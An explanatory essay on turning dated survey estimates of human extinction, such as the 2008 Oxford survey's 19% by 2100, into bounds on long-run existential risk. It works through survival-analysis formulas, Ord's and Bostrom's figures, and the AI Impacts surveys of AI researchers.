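# From survey probabilities with a deadline to long-run estimates of existential risk

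## The two probabilities and how they are written down

Estimates of the risk of human extinction usually come with a deadline. In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median estimate for human extinction from all causes combined was 19% (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*).

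Readers of such a figure often want to know the chance that humanity ever suffers a catastrophe of this kind, whether in 2090 or in the year 9000. That chance must be at least 19% if the chance by 2100 is 19%, since a catastrophe before 2100 is also a catastrophe at some time. How much higher it is depends on how much risk remains after 2100, and people who agree on the 19% can disagree completely about that.

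Comparisons between estimates easily go wrong when the period or the event is vague. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, listed three older estimates. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the 21st century at no better than 50%. Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that it would be misguided to give existential disaster a probability below 25%, with no time limit. The longest horizon can have the lowest number because the estimates come from three people, and Bostrom's is a minimum for a broader event than extinction. But no single person could consistently hold both Leslie's figure and Rees's, because Leslie's five centuries include the one Rees wrote about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a single extinction probability can be informative when its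 time horizon and endpoint are clear, but that without this context its precision can hide large differences between assessments.

### The event

Extinction here means the death of all humans without successors. Bostrom distinguishes two ways the species can end. It can change into something that no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*, or it can die out with nothing to continue it. Only the second counts as extinction here. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, similarly argues that if beings with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being took over from humans, that need not be a catastrophe, whether or not they lived on Earth.

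An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts such catastrophes by their relation to "technological maturity", a state in which civilization is close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching it, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in an irreparably bad way, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects afterwards. Greaves's more concrete examples without extinction are a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never re-emerges and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

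Over any period of a few centuries, the probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of extinction, and it may be much higher. The 19% estimate from Oxford is for extinction only.

A permanent dictatorship is also harder to date than extinction, which happens at a definite time. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after the takeover could not be certain it was permanent. Formulas for risk over time treat the catastrophe as an event with one date, so they need a convention for such cases. The natural one is to date the catastrophe from the moment the loss became irreversible, even if nobody alive could confirm it.

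### Cumulative risk, survival and hazard

The notation comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes until something happens: a patient dies, a machine fails. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the standard definitions. Let T be the time of the catastrophe, counted from the present. The cumulative risk F(t) is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by time t. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that it has not:

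S(t) = 1 − F(t)

For the median Oxford answer, F is 0.19 at the year 2100 and S is 0.81.

An estimate of existential risk has to allow for an infinite T, meaning that the catastrophe never happens. Schultheis and colleagues follow the usual textbook convention that S(t) falls to zero as t grows, which makes the event certain to happen eventually. That is reasonable for patients and machines, but for existential catastrophe it would assume an answer to the question at issue.

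Per-century risk, r, is the probability of catastrophe in one century, given survival to the start of that century. To survive n centuries, humanity has to get through each of them in turn, so the survival probabilities multiply:

S(n) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

Suppose the risk is 20% in the first century and 10% in the second. Then S(2) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the cumulative risk over the two centuries is 28%. This is less than the 30% sum because the second century's 10% applies only to the 80% of cases in which humanity survives the first, so it adds 8 percentage points.

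The formula is correct even if the risks of different centuries are linked, because each r is conditional on survival so far. r₂ must therefore be the risk in the second century given survival through the first. Someone who says "10% in the 22nd century" may instead mean the chance, seen from today, that the end comes in that century. That is a different quantity, which is 8% in the example.

For risk that changes within a century, economists and statisticians use the hazard rate, h(t), the risk per unit of time given survival up to that time. To find it, one takes the chance of catastrophe in a short interval after t, divides by the length of the interval, and lets the interval shrink. Survival then depends on the area under the hazard curve:

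S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the hazard rate is 0.002 per year in the first century and 0.001 per year in the second, the area under the hazard curve is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. S is then e^(−0.3), or about 0.741, and the cumulative risk is about 25.9%. This is a little less than the 28% in the discrete example, although the inputs look the same. A hazard that adds up to 0.2 over a century gives a per-century risk of 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18.1%, because the hazard applies only to the remaining survival probability, which falls during the century. A per-century risk of exactly 20% requires an area of about 0.223.

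When the probabilities are small, the distinction hardly matters. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% per year to calculate its discount rate. Bostrom gives the equivalent over a hundred years as 9.5%. The discrete and continuous formulas both give that figure to one decimal place, while simply adding the annual probabilities would give 10%.

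*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and survival, uses "cumulative risk" to mean the area under the hazard curve. Despite the name, this quantity is not a probability and can be larger than 1. In the example, cumulative risk is 0.3, while F is 0.259. An area of 2 corresponds to an F of about 86%, and an infinite area to certain catastrophe.

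The probability of surviving to a later time t₁, given survival to t₀, is S(t₁)/S(t₀). An estimate made in 2008 therefore needs updating just because the years since then have passed safely.

### What "ever" can mean

Without a deadline, the probability of human extinction is close to 1, whether the present century is dangerous or perfectly safe. Bostrom observes that the human species will cease to exist at some time unless it lasts literally forever. Greaves adds the physical reason, the eventual heat death of the universe, after which no usable energy remains. The unrestricted probability therefore can't distinguish a dangerous century from a safe one. On Greaves's account, early or premature extinction is what is catastrophic, and the literature contains three workable ways to define "early".

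**A long finite horizon.** In the 2009 essay, Bostrom considers extinction within a "very long, but not astronomically long" period and picks one hundred thousand years. The probability of extinction within that period is a value of F, further along the same curve as the figure for 2100, but the cutoff is arbitrary. Conservation biologists face the same problem because they commonly measure a population's viability by its probability of surviving until some time T. Hartig and Drechsler (2008), in *The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning*, note that this measure ignores everything that happens after T. In their model, a planner divides a budget between two threatened species, and under some common scoring rules, changing T alone moves the best plan from an even split to spending nearly everything on one species. They regard the choice of T as a value judgement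 that planners should make openly.

**The time before physical limits** lasts until the universe itself makes further survival impossible. Bostrom says that if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then ends because of hard physical limits, that is not an existential catastrophe. He calls such cases "existential successes". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also writes of surviving until "some external insurmountable limit", perhaps the death of the last stars. The forum post *what is existential security* quotes this passage and gives an example in which the total risk is small even though the limit is very distant. If the limit is a trillion years away and the risk is 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk is about 1%.

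Long-run risk means the cumulative risk over a very long or unbounded future, excluding the eventual physical end of all life. This is the meaning closest to the ordinary word "ever". The end of the Earth's habitability, about a billion years away, is probably not the relevant limit, because on Bostrom's definition, a humanity that died with its planet without ever reaching technological maturity would have suffered an existential catastrophe long before.

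Some authors exclude more than the physical end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define long-run survival as the limit of S(t) as t grows without bound, but their hazard rate covers only catastrophes that humans cause. A civilization that "survives" in their model will still eventually succumb to a natural catastrophe. They cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 per year. At that upper bound, natural catastrophes would contribute about 0.01% over a century, which is negligible beside 19%, but about 11% over a hundred thousand years. Including asteroids and supervolcanoes therefore matters little for a century estimate but could matter a lot for a long-run one.

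**The time before a lasting safe state.** Many writers suspect that the danger is concentrated in a limited period. Bostrom describes the idea of a "critical phase" of one or a few centuries, after which the life expectancy of civilization could become extremely high. Ord calls the state after this period "existential security", in which risk "is low and stays low". One can then ask for the probability that a catastrophe happens before humanity reaches that state.

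This probability is not a point on the curve F(t), because nobody knows when the safe state will arrive, or whether it will. It also leaves out any risk that remains afterwards. Suppose the chance of catastrophe before the safe state is 25%, and the chance of a later catastrophe, if humanity reaches that state, is 2%. Then long-run risk is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 26.5%. Bostrom thinks the later risk might be very small, in which case the risk before the safe state nearly equals the long-run risk. The less safe the supposed safe state is, the more an estimate of the risk "until we are safe" will understate the risk over the whole future.

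### Four ways to say "a century"

The shorter-term probability is also ambiguous, because people discussing existential risk use four phrases almost interchangeably even though the phrases cover different periods.

| Phrase | Period covered | Years left, asked in July 2008 | Years left, asked in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this century" | from now to the end of 2100 | about 92 | about 74 |
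| "before 2100" | from now to the end of 2099 | about 91 | about 73 |
| "the next 100 years" | from now to the same date a century later | 100 | 100 |
| "per century" | any one century, given survival to its start | no fixed dates | no fixed dates |

"By 2100" can mean either of the first two. These differ by only a year, so Bostrom's restatement of the Oxford survey's "prior to 2100" as "before the end of this century" is harmless.

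More often, people confuse a fixed date with a moving window. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* writes "2100 (or in 100 years)" and sets the Oxford figure of 19% by 2100 beside the Stern Review's 9.5% for the next hundred years. The confusion made little difference when those figures were new. If we assume, for illustration, that the hazard rate behind the 19% is constant, it is about 0.23% per year, and the chance over the hundred years from 2008 is 20.6%. The 1.6-point difference is well within the noise of any such survey.

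The gap widens as the deadline approaches. In October 2026, a person who kept that hazard rate would put the chance of extinction before 2100 at about 15.5%, and the chance over the next hundred years still at 20.6%. The fall from 19% to 15.5% would be due entirely to the 18 years that have passed. Someone who had instead expected all of the danger to come after 2026 should still say 19%. Two surveys with the same deadline, taken years apart, therefore cover different lengths of time, and a lower answer in the later one doesn't necessarily mean that respondents have become more optimistic.

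A risk "per century" is a rate, whereas "this century", "before 2100" and "the next 100 years" each refer to a single period that begins now. People quote rates so that they can apply them to one century after another. Changing "19% before 2100" to "19% per century" lengthens the period by only eight or nine years, but it also makes a claim about later centuries, even though the Oxford respondents were not asked about them.

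## When a century estimate is a lower bound

To turn "19% before 2100" into "19% per century", one has to assume something about later centuries. A weaker conclusion needs no such assumption. Anyone who gives extinction before 2100 a probability of 19% must give existential catastrophe at least 19% over the whole future:

F(2100) ≤ F(long run)

The 19% is then a lower bound on this person's long-run risk, a value that the long-run figure cannot fall below, given stated assumptions. There are four assumptions:

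1. The catastrophe is permanent. If it has happened by 2100, it has also happened by every later date.
2. Both probabilities concern the same event, or the event with the deadline is a special case of the event without one.
3. Both probabilities belong to one coherent set of beliefs.
4. The century estimate is unconditional. It is the chance of catastrophe all things considered, and not the chance if, say, governments do nothing.

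Every future in which humanity dies out by 2100 is also one in which an existential catastrophe happens at some time, so extinction by 2100 can't be more probable than an existential catastrophe at any time. This inequality is hard to dispute, but many published estimates fail one of the four conditions.

### Permanence

Bostrom writes in his 2009 essay that the cumulative probability of extinction never falls over time, because "if humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct." In 2013, he considered the possibility that a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans. He still counts humanity's premature extinction as an existential catastrophe in that case, so the new species would not lower F.

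The probability of being in some state can be lower at a later date. Someone who gives a 10% chance that civilization will lie in ruins in 2100 might reasonably give only a 3% chance for the year 3000, if they expect survivors to rebuild within a few centuries in most of those cases. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that the species survives but can never recover from. He was less confident about recovery in *Existential Risks* (2002), because earlier generations may already have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract.

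We can make the question about ruins cumulative in two ways. One is to ask whether civilization will have collapsed at least once by a given date. That probability never falls as the date moves later, but it includes collapses followed by recovery, so it isn't a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe. The other is to ask whether, by that date, a collapse will have happened from which humanity can no longer recover. That probability also never falls, and it is a lower bound.

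The same applies to estimates of dictatorship. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade as a disaster from which humanity could eventually recover. A 5% chance that a world dictatorship exists in 2100 therefore doesn't imply any particular risk of existential catastrophe. If the 5% covers only dictatorships that will never end, the long-run existential risk is at least 5%.

The inequality also depends on what "ever" means. It holds for any finite horizon later than 2100 and for the time before physical limits. It can fail if "ever" means before humanity reaches a lasting safe state. If humanity reached such a state in 2070 and still suffered an unlikely catastrophe in 2090, that catastrophe would count toward F(2100) but not toward the risk before safety. The inequality can also fail if the long-run figure covers only catastrophes that humans cause, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's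 model, while the century estimate covers all causes. Both exceptions are probably tiny over a single century.

### The same event, or a wider one

Bostrom counts every extinction before technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Extinction after humanity has achieved its potential would not count, but few people who worry about extinction by 2100 have this in mind. A more serious complication is that a respondent might count the replacement of humans by worthy successors as extinction. That respondent could consistently give extinction a 19% chance by 2100 and existential catastrophe less than 19% over all time. The definition used here excludes such cases, so the bound holds.

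By contrast, a century estimate of existential catastrophe is not a lower bound on the long-run chance of extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's best-known estimate puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that he takes existential catastrophe to include unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Readers can easily mistake his figure for the chance of extinction, because in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* he describes it as "the chance we don't get through the next hundred years". Someone can agree with his 1 in 6 and still think that extinction is far less likely, even in the long run.

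Estimates of mass death by 2100 don't give a lower bound either, because the survivors of a disaster that killed 10% of humanity could recover. Bostrom argues that humanity could avoid extinction even in a pandemic that killed 95% or more of the world's population, provided some groups quarantined themselves in time. A person can therefore consistently give a 20% chance to a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 2% chance to existential catastrophe ever happening. The 20% is still an upper limit on that person's probability of sudden extinction by 2100, since sudden extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity.

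An estimate for a single cause is a valid lower bound on the total, because the total includes extinction from every cause. Aird's (2020) public database of existential risk estimates lists the 2008 Oxford survey's median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, broken down by cause, including 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 4% for wars and 2% for the single biggest engineered pandemic. Anyone who accepts the 5% figure for AI must put both extinction from all causes by 2100 and long-run existential risk at 5% or more.

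Adding up the probabilities of separate causes raises the lower bound, but only if no catastrophe is counted twice. The Oxford survey also had a figure of 1% for nuclear wars, which presumably overlaps with the 4% for wars. The same care is needed with Bostrom's "direct" way of estimating humanity's chances, which assigns a probability to each way of failing and subtracts the sum from one. In Aird's list, Ord's estimates for the separate causes over the next century add up to about 19%, which is more than his total of 1 in 6. The estimates are rounded, and some may ignore the chance that another catastrophe comes first. A safe lower bound on Ord's total is therefore his largest single estimate, about 10% for AI, rather than the sum.

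### One set of beliefs

Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. Aird also lists a 2017 survey in which AI experts gave a 5% chance that the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, such as extinction. Ord's estimate is twice as high even though it has a deadline and the survey's does not, but this is not an inconsistency, because the estimates come from different people.

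For the same reason, one group's median estimate for the century isn't a lower bound on another group's median long-run estimate. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median estimate in July 2019 for no living humans on 1 January 2100 was 1%. Those forecasters could put long-run risk at 5% without contradicting themselves, and that is well below the 19% that the median Oxford participant gave for extinction by 2100. A long-run estimate from one survey may therefore be lower than a century estimate from another, which would show only that the two groups disagree.

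People also change their minds. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written about four years after his book came out, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. The book's estimate of 1 in 6 is still a lower bound on the long-run estimate he held when he wrote it, but it may not be a lower bound on one he forms later.

### From individuals to a group

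Surveys usually report a median or a mean. If the same respondents answer both questions and each answers coherently, the bound also holds for the group's median or mean.

If no individual's long-run answer is lower than that person's answer for 2100, the mean of the long-run answers can't be lower than the mean for 2100. The same is true of the median. If the median answer for 2100 is m, at least half of the respondents gave m or more for 2100, and each of them must also give m or more for the long run. So at least half of the long-run answers are m or more, and their median can't be below m. The same reasoning works at every rank, so it also covers quartiles, and medians that average the two middle answers.

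Here is an invented survey with five coherent respondents:

| Respondent | By 2100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% |
| B | 5% | 12% |
| C | 19% | 45% |
| D | 30% | 34% |
| E | 50% | 55% |
| **Median** | **19%** | **34%** |
| **Mean** | **21.2%** | **29.8%** |

The median estimate for 2100 is C's, and the median long-run estimate is D's. The 2100 median is still a lower bound on the long-run median, but the gap between 19% and 34% isn't any one person's estimate of the risk after 2100, which matters when extrapolating from group figures.

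It matters that the same people answer both questions. If D and E skip the long-run question, the remaining answers are 3%, 12% and 45%. Their median of 12% is lower than the full group's median of 19% for 2100, even though each person's answers are still coherent. Something similar could happen in a real survey if the people who worry most about the near future refuse to guess about the distant future.

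The mode, or most common answer, can be lower for the long run than for 2100 even when everybody answers both questions. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 10% for 2100 and, in the same order, 5%, 5%, 6%, 15% and 20% for the long run. The mode falls from 10% to 5% even though each person's answer rises.

All of this assumes that respondents answer coherently. But people sometimes give a higher probability to the shorter period, and enough such answers can reverse the order of the group figures.

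### No conditions attached

Many estimates of existential risk are conditional, and these can be far higher than unconditional ones. Aird lists the two kinds on separate sheets of the database. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has given several estimates for existential catastrophe from AI systems that work against humans: about 5% overall, about 10% without additional intervention by people who want to protect the long-term future, and about 70%, with much more uncertainty, if AI capabilities jump suddenly. Aird cautions that Shah may not have meant some of these comments very literally. The estimates are consistent with each other, but only the 5% is a lower bound on his estimate of long-run risk.

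Ord's estimates for AI are an even clearer case. He thinks humanity has about a 20% chance of failing to keep control of its future if it creates something more intelligent than itself. This is higher than his 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes over the next century. The two figures are consistent because he thinks there is only about a 50% chance that humanity will create such an intelligence in that period. His unconditional estimate for AI is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

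Multiplying a conditional estimate by the probability of its condition gives a valid lower bound, though it may be very small. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of about 0.1%.

The condition that readers most often overlook is "if nothing is done", because warnings tend to leave it unstated. Ord's 1 in 6 already allows for a growing effort to reduce the risk. If humanity carried on as usual, he would put the risk about twice as high, at 1 in 3. Suppose a reader accepts the 1 in 3 and thinks there is a 40% chance that humanity does carry on as usual. That reader must then accept a total risk of at least 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13%, but not necessarily 33%.

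### What the respondents believe and what is true

The inequality connects one belief to another. It doesn't show that either belief is right.

Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day because, given what people knew, the probability they had to act on was not zero. To be consistent, a physicist in 1945 who put the chance at 1% would have had to put the chance of existential catastrophe ever happening at 1% or more. Neither the test nor the physicist's consistency gives anyone today a reason to accept the 1% estimate.

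A century estimate is a lower bound on the true long-run risk if it is no higher than that risk, even if it is inaccurate. If the true risk by 2100 is 30%, an estimate of 19% is too low, but it is still a correct lower bound because the long-run risk must be at least 30%. If the true risk is 2% by 2100 and 5% over the whole future, 19% is too high both as an estimate for the century and as a lower bound on the long-run risk.

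There are reasons to suspect such errors. Bostrom points out that scholars who think the threats are severe may be more likely to write books about them, which would make published estimates too alarming on average. The Oxford survey may have a similar problem, since people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are presumably more worried about them than other experts are. Bostrom warns that their views don't necessarily represent those of the wider expert community. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) compared methods for quantifying existential risk and found no single best one. They also found that researchers still often rely on claims from poor applications of these methods, even when more robust estimates exist.

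Ord says each of his estimates could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. If 1 in 6 is three times too high, the correct number is 1 in 18, and the lower bound falls to about 5.6%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this range may be too narrow, and that uncertainty about the order of magnitude might be appropriate.

An estimate can also fall without any change in the world. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. It has since narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C. Partly for this reason, Ord lowered his view of the existential risk from climate change. He calls the change evidential, meaning that researchers learned something about the climate. A lower bound set before the range narrowed may have been too high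 in this respect, even if it reasonably summarized the evidence at the time.

### How loose the bound is

The long-run risk depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability of catastrophe by 2100, and let q be the probability that one happens later, given that none has happened by 2100. Then

F(long run) = p + (1 − p)q

The second term is the chance that humanity gets through to 2100 and suffers a catastrophe afterwards. It can't be negative, which is another way of seeing that p is a lower bound. For p = 19%, the possible results cover a wide range:

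| Later risk given survival, q | Long-run risk | Share of long-run risk that falls before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 19.8% | 96% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 70% |
| 20% | 35.2% | 54% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 32% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 19% |

The bound is close to the long-run risk only when q is small, meaning that the person thinks humanity will be almost safe if it reaches 2100. We can't tell from p whether the person thinks this. The 19% estimate implies only that the long-run risk is somewhere between 19% and 100%.

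The century estimate also matters less for the long-run total as q grows. Suppose new evidence lowers p from 19% to 9%. If q = 0, the long-run risk falls by 10 percentage points. If q = 90%, it falls by only one point, from 91.9% to 90.9%, because 90% of the futures that avoid catastrophe before 2100 have one later.

The formula works in reverse as well. A person who gives both p and a long-run risk F has implicitly given a value for q:

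q = (F − p)/(1 − p)

If F is lower than p, the result is negative. A probability can't be negative, so the two answers are inconsistent. A person's long-run estimate is therefore an upper bound on their century estimate. Someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% over all time can't consistently put it at 19% by 2100.

### Ord's pair of estimates

*The Precipice* (2020) contains both a century estimate and an estimate with no deadline. Aird records them as about 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe by 2120, and about 1 in 2 for the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens and humanity realizes its potential, which Ord equates with "something close to the best future open to us". Both are Ord's estimates from the same book, and neither depends on a special condition, so they can be combined.

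It is tempting to read the second estimate as a long-run risk of 1 in 2. With p = 1/6 and F = 1/2, the formula gives

q = (1/2 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) = (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5

On this reading, if humanity survives the next century, it has a 40% chance of a later catastrophe and a 60% chance of success. Multiplying the 5/6 chance of surviving the century by the 3/5 chance of later success gives the overall 1 in 2.

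But 40% is a maximum. Ord's 1 in 2 is the chance that humanity both avoids every existential catastrophe and fulfills its potential. The other half includes all existential catastrophes, but it may also include futures in which humanity never suffers one and still never comes close to the best future. For example, humanity might keep all its options for as long as the universe allows but make only moderately good use of them. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so failing to fulfill that potential isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe.

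If such disappointing futures have a probability of 10%, long-run risk is 40% and q is 28%. If they have a probability of one third, long-run risk equals the century estimate and q is zero. Ord's two numbers alone are compatible with any q from 0 to 40%.

The probability we should assign to the disappointing futures depends partly on how we define catastrophe. Bostrom's classification includes a technologically mature humanity that permanently achieves only a small part of what was possible. Under this definition, many disappointing futures count as catastrophes, and q moves toward 40%. A future that achieves half of what was possible would still be neither a catastrophe nor close to the best.

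The maximum for q also depends on how Ord's figures are rounded. It is 46% if his "about 1 in 2" stands for a 45% chance of success, and 34% if it stands for 55%. It is safer to say "at most about 40%" than to treat 40% as Ord's estimate of the risk after 2120.

The century estimate alone gives only a lower bound of about 17% on Ord's estimate of long-run risk. The second number adds an upper bound of about 50%, so at least a third of the total existential risk, as Ord sees it, lies in the next hundred years.

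### Bostrom's minimum of 25%

In 2002, Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that the probability of existential disaster was at least 25%, and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He had considered particular dangers and more general arguments, such as what the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life might imply. His estimate has no time limit and doesn't count the eventual physical end of the universe, so it is a long-run estimate in the sense used here.

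Bostrom's 25% is a minimum, so combining it with a century estimate gives a minimum for q, the later risk. Anyone who accepts both Ord's 1 in 6 for the next century and Bostrom's 25% must put q at at least (0.25 − 0.167)/0.833, or 10%. Ord's two figures don't show whether he would accept Bostrom's minimum. They put his long-run risk between 17% and 50%, and most, but not all, of that range is compatible with it.

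Bostrom's own view of the later risk is harder to infer. In 2013, he described estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk in this century as fairly typical among those who had examined the issue. If the long-run risk is at least 25%, a century estimate of 20% implies that q is at least 6%, and one of 10% implies that it is at least 17%. But he was reporting other people's estimates, eleven years after he gave his own, and he added that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. If he had privately put the risk in this century at 25% or more in 2002, his long-run minimum would not have required any later risk.

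## What the surveys ask and what their numbers measure

The lower bound concerns one person's beliefs about one event, whereas survey results also depend on the wording of the question, the format of the reply and who chose to reply. Two sources of extinction estimates, the 2008 Oxford survey and the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, have enough published detail to show how much these factors matter.

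### The Oxford survey of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom call their survey informal. Besides the overall risk of extinction, participants estimated the chance of eight kinds of disaster, each at three levels of severity. The medians were:

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
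| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The estimates fall much more steeply with severity for some causes than for others. The median for natural pandemics falls from 60% to 0.05%, a factor of 1,200. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that many participants thought an AI disaster on that scale would probably kill everyone.

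We can check the 19% against the rows above it. If we leave out nuclear wars, because of the overlap with all wars, and treat the other seven causes as independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.844

The combined risk is then about 16%, three percentage points less than the total participants gave. The true shortfall may be larger, because a war fought with nanotech weapons would count in two rows. Without the row for wars, the combined risk is about 12%.

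One explanation is that the list was incomplete. Sandberg and Bostrom did not mean it to include all the biggest risks, and an extra 4% from unlisted causes would close the gap between 16% and 19%. Some participants added other causes, including climate disasters, resource shortages, asteroid impacts and physics experiments. Several also suggested a totalitarian world government, and anyone who included that in the total was answering a broader question than the one about extinction.

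The gap may also be an artifact of using medians, which don't have to add up. Suppose three people each put 15% on a different cause and zero on the other two. Each cause then has a median of zero, but the median total is 15%. The median total can also be lower than the separate medians imply. If each person puts 10% on two of the three causes, and each leaves out a different one, every cause has a median of 10%. Three independent risks of 10% combine to 27%, but each person's total is 19%. Checking whether the Oxford participants gave coherent answers would require comparing each person's total with that person's answers for the separate causes.

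Sandberg and Bostrom omitted blank answers, although they note that some might have meant a probability of zero. If a fifth of the participants left a row blank and all of them meant zero, the true median would be lower than the published one, falling 37.5% of the way up the list of written answers instead of halfway. The number of blanks may also differ between rows, in which case the medians describe slightly different groups of people.

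Sandberg and Bostrom also warn of unpacking bias, which leads people to give a category a higher probability when its parts are spelled out, and of the availability heuristic, which leads them to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. A form that lists eight kinds of disaster, filled in at a conference about such disasters, seems likely to encourage both. Unpacking would normally make the parts add up to more than the whole, but here they add up to less. Since the medians for the parts needn't add up to the median for the whole, this doesn't show that the participants were free of the bias.

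### The AI Impacts questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals the year before. Each participant received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction.

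All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the deadline. The general version gave "future AI advances" as the cause and set no time limit. The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" at the end. The loss-of-control version gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause and had no time limit. The last column below comes from the journal edition of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025.

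| Version | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 100-year | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Loss-of-control | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Respondents disagreed widely in every version, with standard deviations between 22 and 26 percentage points.

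AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general version. The median had doubled since the 2023 survey, but the mean had risen by only about two points. In 2023, 47% of the people who saw the general version answered 10% or more. The median moves to 10% once that share reaches half, so a shift by a few percent of respondents is enough to double it.

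Portfolio also gives figures for the three versions combined. Among 1,489 respondents, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 16.6% and 47%. If the three versions are the same as in 2023, these combined figures have no single time horizon, since roughly a quarter of the 2023 answers were for the next hundred years and the rest were for all time. Quoting 18.2% as the researchers' estimate for this century, or for all time, would therefore be slightly wrong.

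### When a deadline changes little

The general and 100-year versions differ only in the deadline, so comparing them is a small test of whether the length of the period affects the answers. The median was 5% in both. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower with the deadline, but the standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3.9 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the difference in means could be due to chance.

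The share of people who gave 10% or more is better evidence of an effect. It was six percentage points lower with the deadline, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred such surveys. The deadline therefore probably lowered some answers. The median may not show this because people favour round numbers, and many can move from 10% to 5%, or from 5% to 1%, without changing it.

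Still, the effect is small for a change from one century to the entire future. If we treat the two means as one person's beliefs, the formula for later risk gives

q = (0.162 − 0.144)/(1 − 0.144) ≈ 2%

So a person with these beliefs would think that if AI causes no such catastrophe in the next hundred years, there is only about a 2% chance that it ever will. Close to 90% of the long-run risk from AI would fall within the next hundred years.

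AI researchers might really believe this. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the danger comes mainly when such machines arrive, most of it comes well before 2123. By then, humans would either have lost control or learned to live safely with the technology, so the deadline would exclude little of the risk.

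But another of the researchers' forecasts fits this explanation less well. They gave a 50% chance that by 2116 machines would be able to take over every *occupation*. That leaves a nearly 50% chance that full automation comes after the 100-year deadline or never. If the danger began only with full automation, the 100-year mean should be little more than half the general one, or about 8% to 9%. It was 14.4%. So whether the deadline should have greatly changed a coherent researcher's answer depends on which of the two forecasts better represents what that researcher expects.

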